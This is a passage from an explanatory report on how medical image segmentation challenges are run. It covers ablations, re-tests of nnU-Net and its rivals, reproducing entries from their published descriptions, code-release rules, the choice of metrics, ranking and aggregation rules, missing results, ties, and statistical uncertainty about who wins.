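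Even if every team answered accurately, its answers would not separate the causes of its result. A team determined to win starts earlier, uses a better computing cluster, studies its failures and combines more networks. If it wins, its description lists all of these, and nobody can tell which mattered. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge in the *BIAS* guideline that the feature that makes one algorithm better than its rivals usually remains unknown.

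### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can separate the causes of a difference in scores by changing one part of a system and keeping everything else the same. In an ablation, they remove a component, train the system again and measure how much the score changes.

*Lightweight image segmentation for echocardiography* (2025) uses nnU-Net to outline parts of the heart on ultrasound images. Removing augmentation significantly worsened the Dice coefficient and the boundary error, except for the Dice coefficient of one heart chamber. Deep supervision, which trains a network's intermediate layers directly as well as its final output, made no significant difference. A team could have listed both in its method description as reasons for its success, but only augmentation clearly contributed.

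The same experiments show that a component's value can depend on the rest of the system. nnU-Net's last step, which cleans up its outlines, did not significantly improve the full system, but it improved the results for two of the three heart structures in the version trained without augmentation. An ablation therefore shows what a component adds to one system, and the result may not hold for another.

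Eisenmann and colleagues point out other limits of ablations. Ablations test only the system a team submitted, not the strategy that led to it, such as time spent studying failures. They can cover only a few components because each test requires more training, and they use a lot of energy.

### nnU-Net and the re-test of its rivals

A controlled re-test extends the method from one system's components to whole systems. The best-known example in medical imaging grew out of nnU-Net, first released in 2018. nnU-Net uses the U-Net, a network from 2015 that condenses an image in steps to recognise what it shows, then expands it again to mark the exact outline. Researchers had proposed many modified versions of the U-Net, but nnU-Net's developers left the design largely unchanged and automated the choices about how to configure and train it. Their program measures the properties of a new dataset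 and uses them to set the network's depth, the size of the image pieces it trains on, the resolution and the training schedule.

A U-Net configured in this way matched or beat most of the published modifications. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which compares large pretrained models with networks trained for one task, concludes from this that setting up a baseline is part of the scientific method, not just a technical detail. A new design can look better than the U-Net only because its inventors set up the U-Net badly.

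In 2024, nnU-Net's developers tested whether newer designs deserved their reputation. For *nnU-Net Revisited*, they ran 19 systems on six public datasets, using the same graphics processor for each. They split each dataset into the same five parts for every system and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Only one of the systems had been trained on other images beforehand. The table gives the average Dice coefficient over the six datasets for seven of the systems.

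| System | Average Dice | Training time, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt, a U-Net with modernised building blocks | 0.881 | 68 |
| U-Net with residual connections | 0.871 | 24 |
| The same network with Mamba layers added | 0.871 | 24 |
| Original nnU-Net | 0.868 | 9 |
| CoTr, part transformer | 0.858 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR, a transformer, run in nnU-Net | 0.837 | 15 |
| SwinUNETR run in Auto3DSeg | 0.759 | 9 |

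Mamba layers and transformers, both first developed for language, relate distant parts of an image to one another. The inventors of the Mamba version had reported that it beat nnU-Net, and it did so again in the re-test, by a small margin. But they had also added residual connections, shortcuts that make deep networks easier to train. When the nnU-Net team switched off the Mamba layers and kept everything else, the score stayed the same. The paper's description of the system was correct, but its explanation of the gain was wrong, and nobody could have discovered the error by reading the paper.

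The two SwinUNETR rows show the same network in two frameworks, the programs that prepare the images and control the training. SwinUNETR's average was 0.078 higher in nnU-Net than in Auto3DSeg, and it scored higher in nnU-Net on five of the six datasets. This difference is much larger than the difference between most of the network designs. A method description that names only the network therefore leaves out choices that can affect the results more than the network does.

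Auto3DSeg had also won the 2023 edition of KiTS, a contest in outlining kidney tumours. In the re-test, its best network scored 0.811 on the contest's data, compared with 0.860 for the original nnU-Net. The contest and the re-test measured different things because the winning team had worked to get the most out of the framework, while the re-test used its automatic settings. Somebody choosing a program to use with its automatic settings should give more weight to the re-test, and somebody with an experienced team might reasonably look at the contest.

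The re-test has a weakness, because nnU-Net's developers ran the competition and tested most of the rivals inside their own framework. They answer that a conventional network also did best of the three they tried in Auto3DSeg, so the advantage of these networks does not come from nnU-Net alone. They also limit their conclusion to networks trained from scratch on fairly small datasets and expect that transformers may do better with more data.

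### Re-tests since 2024

A larger re-test by a different group produced similar results on familiar data and more favourable ones on unfamiliar data. In *U-Bench*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 100 published variants of the U-Net on 28 collections of two-dimensional images, from skin photographs to CT slices. They trained the networks on 20 of the collections and kept the other eight to test performance on images from a new source.

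On images from the same source as the training data, more than 80% of the variants showed no statistically significant improvement over the plain U-Net. The best variant of each year improved by only 1–2% on average over the decade. On the unseen collections, the average improvement was more than 3% for most types of image. For three-quarters of the image types, more than half of the variants that beat the U-Net on these collections did so by a significant margin. A challenge whose test images come from the same hospital as its training images would miss most of this progress.

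Tang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the newer designs generalise better because they take in more of the image at once. Their experiment cannot confirm this because they used each inventor's own settings, including pretrained weights where these existed. Some variants had therefore been trained on many more images than the plain U-Net, which could also help them generalise. *nnU-Net Revisited* warns against this confusion. The comparison shows which published packages work better on new sources, but not whether their designs are the reason.

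Tang, Dong and colleagues surveyed 100 recent papers and found that 73% did not test for statistical significance and 84% did not test on unseen collections. Even if the papers had described everything else completely, a reader would still not have known whether the new network was better.

nnU-Net remained hard to beat in 2026. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (2026) notes that top-ranked entries to recent brain-tumour challenges were still based on it. This is weaker evidence than a re-test, since a popular program will appear near the top partly because so many teams use it. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, moreover, an older edition of the brain-tumour data barely distinguished between methods, with most of them scoring between 0.90 and 0.915. In the November 2026 experiments with coding agents, nnU-Net kept a clear lead only on three-dimensional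 scans.

### Rebuilding entries from their descriptions

Fell and colleagues tested how much a paper conveys about a method by rebuilding three leading algorithms for the CAMELYON contests of 2016 and 2017, using only the published descriptions. They chose the winner of the 2016 contest, the leader of the 2017 table, and the method with the best published results on the 2016 images. All three algorithms divide very large images of microscope slides into small patches, classify each patch with a neural network, and combine the results into a map of suspected cancer.

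| Algorithm | Task and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 winner | Telling slides with cancer from healthy ones (AUC) | 0.923 | 0.493 |
| 2016 winner | Locating each tumour (FROC) | 0.693 | 0.371 |
| 2017 leader | Grading the spread in each patient (kappa) | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Best published result on the 2016 images | Telling slides with cancer from healthy ones (AUC) | 0.967 | 0.718 |
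| Best published result on the 2016 images | Locating each tumour (FROC) | 0.873 | 0.03 |

AUC is the probability that a system gives a random slide with cancer a higher score than a random healthy slide, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FROC is higher when a system finds more tumours with fewer false alarms, and kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The rebuilt 2016 winner was no better than guessing at separating test slides with cancer from healthy ones. The comparison for the 2017 leader is less exact because the published and rebuilt scores come from different sets of slides.

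The papers usually described the neural networks well but the image preparation badly. Two sources on the 2016 winner gave different patch sizes, 256 and 224 pixels, and Fell and colleagues had to guess that the team had cropped the larger patches to make the smaller ones. The 2017 leader's paper mentioned 24 measurements per map but listed only 21. It also described adding the network's mistakes to the training set but didn't give their number. Fell and colleagues' rebuilt version made 450,000 such mistakes, ten times the number of healthy patches it had started with, so they added only the 45,000 worst.

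They judged 13 steps of the 2016 winner's method and found enough information for only three. For the 2017 leader, none of the 12 steps had everything they needed. The third paper's fuller description helped, but it did not let them reproduce the system. It covered seven of 11 steps adequately, and the rebuilt version came close to the published AUC on the validation slides (0.986 against 0.99), but it did much worse on the test slides and located almost no tumours correctly without false alarms.

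Some of the shortfall may come from the people doing the rebuilding, who left out colour correction where the papers were unclear, used default settings for some programs and could not try many alternatives. The study covers only three methods and does not show that the published results were wrong. Fell and colleagues also cite a 2021 study that rebuilt one slide-analysis method and found its results broadly reproducible.

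Source code removes much of the guesswork about a method. In *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined and re-ran the ten winning programs from a 2017 Kaggle contest, which offered $1 million for predicting lung cancer from chest CT scans. The rules required winners to release their code under an open-source licence. Many of the programs depended on old or customised software that no longer worked with current versions, so Yu and colleagues built a container for each program. They list only one final score per team, so the study shows that the programs can run again but not how closely each reproduces its original score.

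Complete code from all ten winning teams made it possible to compare their methods step by step, but the comparison did not explain their ranking. The teams prepared the scans, found suspicious spots and classified patients in different ways, yet their scores were close. The error measure ranged from 0.400 for the first team to 0.441 for the tenth, and answering "50%" for every patient would have given 0.69. Nine teams used extra public scans, mostly from an earlier lung contest, but the team that used none came sixth.

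A study's code can also contradict its paper. *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce a brain-imaging study whose authors had shared their code. The code was extremely useful, but it computed the imaging measurements and divided the patients for testing differently from how the paper described, so a system built from the paper alone would have been different.

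### Rules on releasing code, and their costs

Challenges now vary widely in how much they require teams to disclose about their methods. T3Challenge25, a 2025 contest, let teams appear on the leaderboard without a paper and required one only for awards. Under such a rule, readers learn most about the leading teams' methods and may learn nothing about the others.

The MIDL conference sets a stricter standard for the challenges it hosts. Its *Call for challenges* requires organisers to make entrants publish their trained weights and the code for running the system, with a permissive licence and the file needed to build a container. Organisers must also support the challenge for at least five years. Others can then test every system on their own scans. But the requirement does not cover training, so researchers could not use the released material to retrain a system with one component removed.

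The DRAGON challenge, a contest in analysing the text of medical reports, goes further by asking for everything other scientists need to replicate the method exactly, along with a document explaining it. Teams may keep their code private while they prepare a paper, which removes a common objection to openness, the fear that a rival will publish first.

Companies that sell their software have a stronger objection. Maier-Hein and colleagues would ideally like every competing method to be open source, but they acknowledge in their 2018 study that this could be a problem for industry. Fell and colleagues suspect that commercial interests already keep some details out of papers.

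A large enough prize can persuade companies to enter a challenge that requires disclosure. The 2017 lung cancer contest offered a million dollars and required winners to make their solutions open source, and teams from the companies Aidence, Therapixel and Owkin all finished in the top ten. Few medical challenges can offer that much, though, and a company with a finished product has more to lose from disclosure than one still building its first.

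In REG2025, a contest in writing pathology reports from microscope slides, the top five teams had to give the organisers their source code, and only teams whose results the organisers could reproduce received a prize, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026). Readers can therefore be more confident that the winning scores are genuine, but because the code stayed private, they cannot use it to study why those systems won or to build on them.

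Released code also has little value if nobody can follow it. *PET Rapid Image Reconstruction Challenge (PETRIC)* (2025) reports that all three top teams in a contest to speed up the computation of PET images released their programs, some of which may lack thorough documentation. The organisers added containers with all the necessary software, so that others could at least run the programs. Such work helps later entrants, who often start from existing methods. In the 2021 survey, 42% of respondents developed their system by going through the literature and building on existing methods, which was the most common approach.

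## How scores become a ranking

A system's rank depends on its outputs and on how the organisers turn them into a ranking, so knowing how every system works is not enough to explain why one came first and another fifth. The organisers choose one or more metrics, score each case, and combine the scores across cases and then across metrics. They also need rules for missing results and ties.

The rule used to rank systems can change which one wins. In an invented example, systems A and B each outline a tumour in the scans of three patients. A's Dice scores are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, and B's are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80. A is slightly better on two patients but fails on the third. If the rule compares average scores, B wins with 0.83 against A's 0.70. If it ranks the systems on each patient and then averages the ranks, A wins.

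### What the metric counts

The metric determines which errors lower a score, and organisers have made very different choices. Maier-Hein and colleagues counted 97 metrics in the challenges held up to 2016, and about half of them appeared in only one task. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) examined the reasons organisers gave for their metrics in 138 competitions between 2018 and 2022. In 24% of the competitions, organisers cited common practice in the field.

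Segmentation challenges commonly use the Dice coefficient, which can stay high even when a system misses a tumour. If a patient has one metastasis of 1,000 voxels and four of 10 voxels each, a system that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the other four scores 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,040) = 0.98. A system that finds all five but outlines them roughly might score 0.85, although it is far more useful to a doctor checking whether the cancer has spread. The Dice coefficient treats everything marked in a scan as one region, so the small metastases hardly affect it.

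Organisers can expose the difference by counting lesions. The F1 score for lesions is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of lesions found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of lesions missed. This is the Dice formula with lesions in place of voxels. The system that missed four metastases scores 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33, and the one that found all five scores 1. Organisers then have to define when a lesion counts as found, for example by setting a minimum overlap with the reference.

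*TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in outlining liver lesions on CT in which the gap between the two kinds of score was large. On scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, the best system of the 2025 edition had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.754, about as high as the agreement between two radiologists (0.742 on 16 scans). But for lesions smaller than 100 mm³ (a ball about 6 mm across), the entries' F1 score averaged less than 0.35, and less than 0.15 on scans without dye. Finding such small metastases early can change a patient's treatment.

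### Distances between boundaries

To take account of where the errors lie, which the Dice coefficient does not, organisers often add the Hausdorff distance. With $P$ for the points on the predicted boundary, $R$ for those on the reference boundary and $d$ for the distance between two points, it is

$$\text{HD}(P,R) = \max\left\{\max_{p \in P}\,\min_{r \in R} d(p,r),\ \max_{r \in R}\,\min_{p \in P} d(p,r)\right\}$$

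The Hausdorff distance between a predicted boundary and a reference boundary is the largest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other. It is 0 when the boundaries are identical and has no fixed upper limit.

The Hausdorff distance depends only on the worst point, so one mistake can decide the score. Suppose a liver outline lies within 2 mm of the reference everywhere, but the system also marks a speck 80 mm away. The Hausdorff distance is then about 80 mm, while the Dice coefficient barely changes. A variant, HD95, replaces the largest distance in each direction with the 95th percentile. If the speck contributes fewer than 5% of the boundary points, HD95 is at most 2 mm.

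Maier-Hein and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by re-analysing past challenges. They asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges of 2015 for the Dice coefficient, the Hausdorff distance and HD95 of every algorithm on every test case, and 13 could supply them. From the 124 tasks in these challenges, they excluded those with fewer than three algorithms or only one test case, and one task whose organisers had argued against using the Hausdorff distance, which left 56. They ranked the algorithms by each metric separately, using the most common rule, the mean over all cases, and then changed one choice at a time.

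Switching from the Hausdorff distance to HD95 radically changed the order in some tasks. In one, the algorithm ranked last of ten moved to first. Under the original distance, an algorithm with good outlines and a few distant specks can finish behind one with mediocre outlines and no specks.

The better distance depends on how the outline will be used. If a program passes it straight to a radiotherapy machine, the original distance is more suitable because a speck 80 mm away matters a great deal. If a technician checks every outline and can delete the speck with one click, HD95 better reflects the remaining work. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues point out that a stray mark in the expert's reference affects the original distance as much as one in the prediction, so a system can drop in the ranking because of the expert's mistake. They also note that programs extract the boundary from the marked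 voxels in different ways, so two programs can give different distances for the same pair of outlines.

### Matching the metric to the medical question

*Metrics reloaded* gives the most detailed guidance on this choice. A consortium of more than 70 experts developed it between 2020 and 2022 through workshops and repeated surveys, and published it in a journal in 2024. Organisers start by describing their problem as a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as how small the structures are, whether their exact edges matter, how much experts disagree and whether some scans contain no target at all. They then follow decision trees from these properties to a set of metrics.

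| The medical question | Recommended metrics |
|---|---|
| Outlining one large structure, such as a liver | Dice coefficient or IoU, with a boundary metric |
| Outlining where marking too much is worse than too little, or the reverse | $F_\beta$ score, which weights the two errors differently |
| Outlining thin tubes, such as blood vessels | Centerline Dice, which takes the midlines into account |
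| Outlining where experts disagree about the exact edge | Normalised surface distance, the share of the boundary that lies within a set tolerance |
| Finding and outlining several separate objects | A detection metric, then outline quality for each object found |
| Diagnosing a whole image | AUC, with a score at the threshold that doctors would use |

Organisers must first decide what kind of problem the challenge poses, and the consortium sees many mistakes at this step. They often treat the search for lesions as an outlining problem because the reference annotations are outlines. *Metrics reloaded* advises treating it as a detection problem if many of the lesions are small. It also warns against choosing a metric because the networks were trained to maximise it, as often happens with the Dice coefficient. Organisers should choose the metric to suit the medical question, and developers can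 then train for it.

The consortium couldn't measure whether one set of metrics is better than another, since nobody knows the "best" metrics for a given use. It relied on agreement among its members, a public survey and worked examples. Every part of the framework won the support of more than 90% of the members in the final vote. The advice is therefore a good record of what specialists consider sensible, but this agreement doesn't show that challenges following the advice pick systems that help patients more.

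### Combining the cases

Once each case has a score, organisers can rank the systems in two ways. In aggregate-then-rank, they average each system's scores over all cases and order the systems by the average. In rank-then-aggregate, they order the systems on each case and average each system's ranks. The results for A and B also depend on which other systems take part. The table includes C, which scores 0.60 on every case, and D, which scores 0.50.

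| Rule | A | B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 0.70 | 0.83 | B |
| Median Dice | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |
| Mean rank, only A and B enter | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Mean rank, C joins | 1.67 | 1.67 | Tie |
| Mean rank, C and D join | 2.00 | 1.67 | B |

The mean depends on the size of the differences between systems. A fails on the third patient, scoring 0.50 below B, and its two small wins total only 0.10, so B has the higher mean. The median is the middle score, 0.90 for A, so it doesn't reflect how badly A failed on the third patient. Ranks record only which system was ahead on each case, so each of A's narrow wins counts as much as B's large one.

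Adding C and D changes the winner, although neither comes close to winning. On the first two patients, both rank below A and B, so A's and B's ranks stay the same. On the third, A's score of 0.30 is worse than C's and D's, so A's rank falls from second to fourth. A team could therefore lose first place because two weak systems entered, or keep it because their developers dropped out. A laboratory could also cause this deliberately by entering several weak systems that are reliable on the cases its rival finds hard.

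Some organisers use mean ranks because this method needs no worst possible value for a metric such as the Hausdorff distance, and because one extreme distance cannot dominate the result. But mean ranks were rare in challenges up to 2016. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that, among tasks that ranked systems by a single metric, 76% aggregated scores before ranking and 1% ranked before aggregating.

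Organisers also have to choose what counts as a case. Some programs pool the voxels of all patients and compute one Dice coefficient for the whole test set. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues point out that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, does this by default. Suppose the tumours of the first two patients have 10,000 voxels each and the third patient's has 100, and that every predicted outline is as large as its reference. The pooled Dice coefficient is then about 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B, and A wins because the tumour it fails on contains only half a percent of the voxels. In TriALS, Elbatel and colleagues computed the coefficient both ways, and the pooled version was consistently higher than the per-patient average because large lesions dominated it. *Metrics reloaded* recommends scoring each image first. If one patient contributes several images, or several hospitals contribute patients,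 organisers should also take that grouping into account. Otherwise a patient with 50 images will count 50 times as much as a patient with one.

### Measuring how much a ranking changes

To compare the rankings that two rules produce, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of systems and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in the opposite order and no ties,

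$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. The mean Dice coefficient ranks the four systems B, A, C, D, and the median ranks them A, B, C, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of systems, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau would be the same if the rankings had the same winner and differed only in the order of C and D. It measures general agreement, so it can be high even when two rules disagree about the winner.

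Maier-Hein and colleagues found that in the 2015 challenges, how results were combined across cases substantially affected the ranking, and in some tasks almost every team changed place. In one task they use as an example, replacing the mean with the median gave a tau of 0.74. In another, ranking before aggregating gave 0.85. Both tasks had critical changes in their rankings despite these seemingly high values.

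### Combining several metrics

Most guidance recommends more than one metric, so organisers must also decide how to combine the metrics into one final rank. Maier-Hein and colleagues counted ten different methods that organisers used to do this.

One method ranks the systems on each metric and averages the ranks. Suppose A and B have mean Hausdorff distances of 4 mm and 6 mm, because B tends to leave small specks. (A's poor Dice coefficient on the third patient need not raise its distance much, since marking only the centre of a tumour 6 mm across puts the boundary little more than 1 mm off.) B is first on mean Dice and A is first on distance, so they tie at an average rank of 1.5. If C then enters with a mean distance of 5 mm and the lowest mean Dice, B falls to third on distance and its average rank becomes 2, while A stays at 1.5 and wins. The result therefore again depends on which other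 systems enter, even though the organisers averaged the cases before ranking.

Another method converts every metric to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results. The winner can then depend on how the organisers set the scale. If they give a distance of 10 mm or more a score of 0, A has 0.60 for distance and B has 0.40, and A wins by 0.65 to 0.62 overall. If they give 0 only to distances of 50 mm or more, A has 0.92 and B has 0.88, and B wins by 0.86 to 0.81. The images provide no basis for choosing between 10 mm and 50 mm. The organisers of the 2007 liver contest scaled each error to the variation between human experts, so their scale was at least based on something measured.

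Combining metrics can also count the same property twice. An average of the Dice coefficient, IoU and the Hausdorff distance, for example, gives two-thirds of the weight to overlap. *Metrics reloaded* therefore advises against combining closely related metrics in a ranking. The mistake is easy to make because many metrics have several names. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues found that the organisers of three of the 138 competitions had unknowingly ranked systems by two versions of the same metric.

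### Missing results

A case may have no result because the program crashed, the system found no tumour, or the team chose not to submit one. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) includes a rule for missing results among the basic elements of any ranking, along with the metrics and the test cases. Up to 2016, the organisers of 82% of tasks gave no such rule, and several averaged only the results they received.

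Ignoring missing results rewards a team for leaving out its failures. If A omits the third patient, its mean Dice coefficient rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and it beats B, which has 0.83. If the organisers count the missing result as 0, A's mean falls to 0.60. When organisers average ranks instead, they usually give a missing result last place on that case. A was already last on the third patient, so the omission doesn't change its average rank.

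Maier-Hein and colleagues measured how much this trick could have changed rankings in 2015. For each algorithm, they deleted the results with a Dice coefficient below 0.5, kept all of its rivals' results, and ranked all the algorithms again by mean Dice. Of the 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first. In 9% of the 56 tasks, every team could have won this way. Teams do not know their own Dice scores before they submit, but the researchers argue that outlines this poor are fairly easy to recognise by eye. The study offers no evidence that any of these teams used the trick.

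Organisers can set a missing Dice coefficient to 0, its worst value. The Hausdorff distance has no worst value, so *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) suggests using the largest distance possible in the image, or converting distances to a scale from 0 to 1 and assigning the worst value on that scale. Organisers can also refuse incomplete entries, as in the 2026 CHIMERA-agent challenge. Teams that submit algorithms instead of results can't omit a case by hand as easily, but they can still write a program that returns an empty result when its confidence is low, so organisers need a rule for empty results too.

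When the reference for a healthy patient contains no tumour and the system correctly marks none, the Dice formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined. If the system marks a single voxel, the coefficient is 0. Organisers who give the correct empty result a score of 1 therefore make healthy patients all-or-nothing cases, which can outweigh many small differences in outline quality. They can avoid this by scoring healthy patients separately, with a metric that counts false alarms.

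### Ties

Average scores rarely tie exactly, but if A's missing result counts as 0, A and C both have a mean of 0.60. Organisers may then rank both systems 2, 2.5 or 3. There is no agreed convention, and the choice can affect the final order when a ranking averages ranks over many cases.

Near-ties matter more. Experts' own outlines differ, and *Metrics reloaded* advises taking this into account when choosing the number of decimal places, adding that more than one is often not useful. Suppose the organisers treat any difference in Dice below 0.1 as a tie. A and B then tie on the first two patients, with a rank of 1.5 each, and B wins the third. The mean ranks become 1.67 for A and 1.33 for B, so B now wins, although the same rule favoured A before near-ties counted as ties.

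Counting scores within a set tolerance as ties can give inconsistent results. For example, 0.90 may tie with 0.82, and 0.82 with 0.74, while 0.90 and 0.74 do not tie. Organisers can avoid this by sorting scores into fixed bands, but a band boundary at 0.80 would then separate 0.799 from 0.801.

### Which expert's outline

Every metric compares a system's output with a reference annotation, so a different annotator can produce a different ranking. Suppose a second expert marks only the centre of the third patient's tumour because they think the rest is swelling. System A, which also marked only the centre, would then beat B on all three patients.

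Maier-Hein and colleagues could test this in only four of the 2015 tasks, those with separate annotations by more than one observer. Three tasks had two observers and one had five, which gives 13 pairs of observers. The two observers' annotations led to different rankings in 2 of the 13 pairs under the Dice coefficient, 6 under the Hausdorff distance and 8 under HD95. The lowest values of tau were 0.78, −0.02 and 0.07 respectively. A tau near 0 means that the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

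Ten of the 13 comparisons come from the single task with five observers, so the percentages are weak evidence about challenges in general. They do fit how the metrics work. If two experts disagree about a faint extension of a tumour, the overlap may change by a few percent but the greatest distance by centimetres.

In the TriALS challenge, the two radiologists reading scans without contrast dye either agreed almost perfectly about a lesion or disagreed about whether it was there at all. Elbatel and colleagues therefore scored entries on these scans against both the lesions an expert had marked on the scan itself and a fuller set that also drew on the patient's scans with dye. Because the fuller set includes lesions that may not be visible without dye, they compared entries with it mainly on detection metrics and gave less weight to boundary distances.

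The choice of reference changed the apparent rate of progress. On the Egyptian test scans, which both editions used, the best Dice coefficient against the fuller reference rose from 0.429 in 2024 to 0.471 in 2025. Against the visible lesions, it barely changed, from 0.553 to 0.552. The fuller reference is better for judging whether systems now catch more disease, and the visible one for judging whether they have become better at reading the scan.

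### Conditions that a ranking should meet

These examples raise the question of whether some rules are simply wrong. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024) approach it in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* by stating three axioms that any ranking by performance should satisfy.

Their first axiom requires that adding or removing a system not change the order of the others. Averaging ranks violates it, as the example of C and D showed. Any rule that scores each system using only its own results, such as the mean or the median, satisfies it. Under the axiom, tied systems can receive any rank between the best and worst places they occupy, so 2, 2.5 and 3 are all acceptable for A and C.

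The second axiom concerns a quantity called satisfaction, which measures how good each possible outcome is for the task. If system A's outcomes are certain to be no better than system B's, A must not rank above B.

The third condition is that switching at random between systems should never beat the best of them or do worse than the worst. Some familiar scores fail this condition, including the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of ill patients that a system identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). A system that calls everyone ill has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its score is 0. A system that calls everyone healthy also scores 0. Tossing a coin for each patient to choose between these two systems gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, and so a score of 0.5.

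Piérard and colleagues then describe a family of scores that meets all three axioms. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the satisfaction is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the organisers assign an importance $I$ to each of the four outcomes: true positive, true negative, false positive and false negative. The score is

$$R_I = \frac{I_{tp}P_{tp} + I_{tn}P_{tn}}{I_{tp}P_{tp} + I_{tn}P_{tn} + I_{fp}P_{fp} + I_{fn}P_{fn}}$$

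where each $P$ is the share of patients with that outcome. Equal importances give ordinary accuracy. Setting $I_{tn}$ to 0 and $I_{tp}$ to twice the importance of an error gives the F1 score, which is the same as the Dice coefficient when the items are voxels.

In a hypothetical screening test of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, system X finds 9 cancers and raises 90 false alarms, while system Y finds 6 and raises 30. Y has the higher accuracy, 0.966 to 0.909. If a missed cancer is given a weight of 50 and every other outcome a weight of 1, X has the higher weighted accuracy, 0.867 to 0.808. The order switches when a missed cancer counts about 22 times as much as a false alarm. Doctors and patients can debate that figure, which is much more useful than debating the merits of accuracy in the abstract.

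*The Tile* (2024) illustrates this dependence by arranging the possible scores for two-class problems on a square. It uses Kendall's tau to show how closely each score's ranking agrees with the others. *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains* (2025) gives the two coordinates as the importance of true positives relative to all correct answers and the importance of missed cases relative to all errors. Scores with the same coordinates produce the same ranking. An organiser could mark on the square where X wins and where Y wins, and a hospital could look up which one wins under its own priorities.

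The axioms sometimes conflict with the advice of *Metrics reloaded*. Its decision trees include balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity when there are two classes) and the Matthews correlation coefficient among the options for classifying images. Piérard and colleagues find that balanced accuracy is suitable for ranking only if the proportion of ill patients is fixed. A shared test set fixes that proportion, so a challenge can rank systems by balanced accuracy. By their tests on two-class problems, the Matthews coefficient is unsuitable even then, because it fails the condition on random switching. An organiser who doesn't find that condition compelling may still want to use the coefficient as a secondary measure.

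The theory has had little time to influence challenges. It guarantees only that a ranking is consistent with the stated importances, and cannot determine what those importances should be. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, a 2026 text that Piérard co-wrote, recommends that a future challenge publish rankings under several scores, because the usual single aggregate score is theoretically fragile.

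### When to name a winner

Because the choice of rule can make either A or B the winner, a ranking can seem arbitrary. Maier-Hein and colleagues write that a challenge's design, and not only the value of the methods, may determine which algorithm receives attention. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of merging several rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of them closely related to the first axiom. His theorem covers rules that use only the order of the systems on each case. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but only by assuming that an improvement from 0.30 to 0.35 on one patient is worth as much as one from 0.85 to 0.90 on another.

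The choice of ranking method looks much less arbitrary once the organisers say what the system is for. If a hospital will use the outlines without checking them, A's failure on the third patient is serious, and the median is the wrong summary because it hides that failure. A patient whose scan the program cannot process still needs an outline, so a missing result has to count as a failure. If small tumours matter as much as large ones, pooling the voxels is wrong. These considerations all favour B.

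If a radiologist will check every outline and redraw the bad ones, A may be the better choice. With A, the radiologist redraws one outline and might accept the other two unchanged, whereas with B all three might need small corrections. Correction time would then be the natural metric, and the median Dice coefficient could be a defensible substitute if failures are rare and easy to spot.

Even a clearly stated medical aim leaves other choices open. It does not determine whether the Hausdorff distance should use the 95th percentile or the 90th, how to number ties, exactly how many millimetres of boundary error equal a given loss of overlap, or which of two competent experts drew the right outline. Registering these choices in advance guards against favouritism but does not make them less arbitrary, so organisers also need to compute the ranking under the reasonable alternatives. If B stays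 first with either expert's outlines and with any sensible weight for the boundary distance, it deserves to be ranked first.

Organisers should not name a single winner if first place changes under these alternatives, if the lead is so small that a different sample of test patients could reverse it, or if the systems serve uses with different priorities, like X and Y in the screening example. They can instead publish the scores for each metric and name the leading group, or name one winner for each use.

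Maier-Hein and colleagues also ask whether challenges should announce winners at all, since competition may lead teams to spend their effort tuning for one contest's rules. They mention that collaborative challenges without winners have worked in mathematics, but acknowledge that competition is a strong incentive to take part, especially for researchers from other fields. They suggest studying the DREAM challenges further, which combine competition with collaboration.

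## How certain a first place is

Even if organisers fix the metric, the ranking rule and the reference outlines in advance, a system A that finishes first with a mean Dice coefficient 0.01 above system B's may not be the better system. The test set may contain patients whose scans suit A. A's training may also have gone unusually well. A neural network starts from random settings and sees its images in random order, so training the same network twice produces two slightly different systems. And if A was one of fifty entries, some were bound to be lucky, and lucky entries tend to rank near the top.

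### The luck of the test cases

Take a test set of 62 cases. For each case, subtract B's Dice coefficient from A's. Some differences are positive and some negative. Their mean is A's lead of 0.01, and suppose their standard deviation is 0.08. The standard error, which measures how much the mean difference typically varies from one set of 62 patients to another, is then

$$\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{62}} \approx 0.010$$

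A's lead is about one standard error. If there was no prior reason to favour either system, the chance that B is really at least as good as A is about 16%, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than one standard error below its mean. With 620 cases, the standard error falls to 0.0032, so the lead is more than three standard errors and that chance falls to about 0.1%.

The spread of the differences is smaller when both systems struggle with the same patients, which is why a shared test set makes comparisons more precise. If A and B have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ across patients, and $r$ is the correlation between their scores, the standard deviation of the differences is

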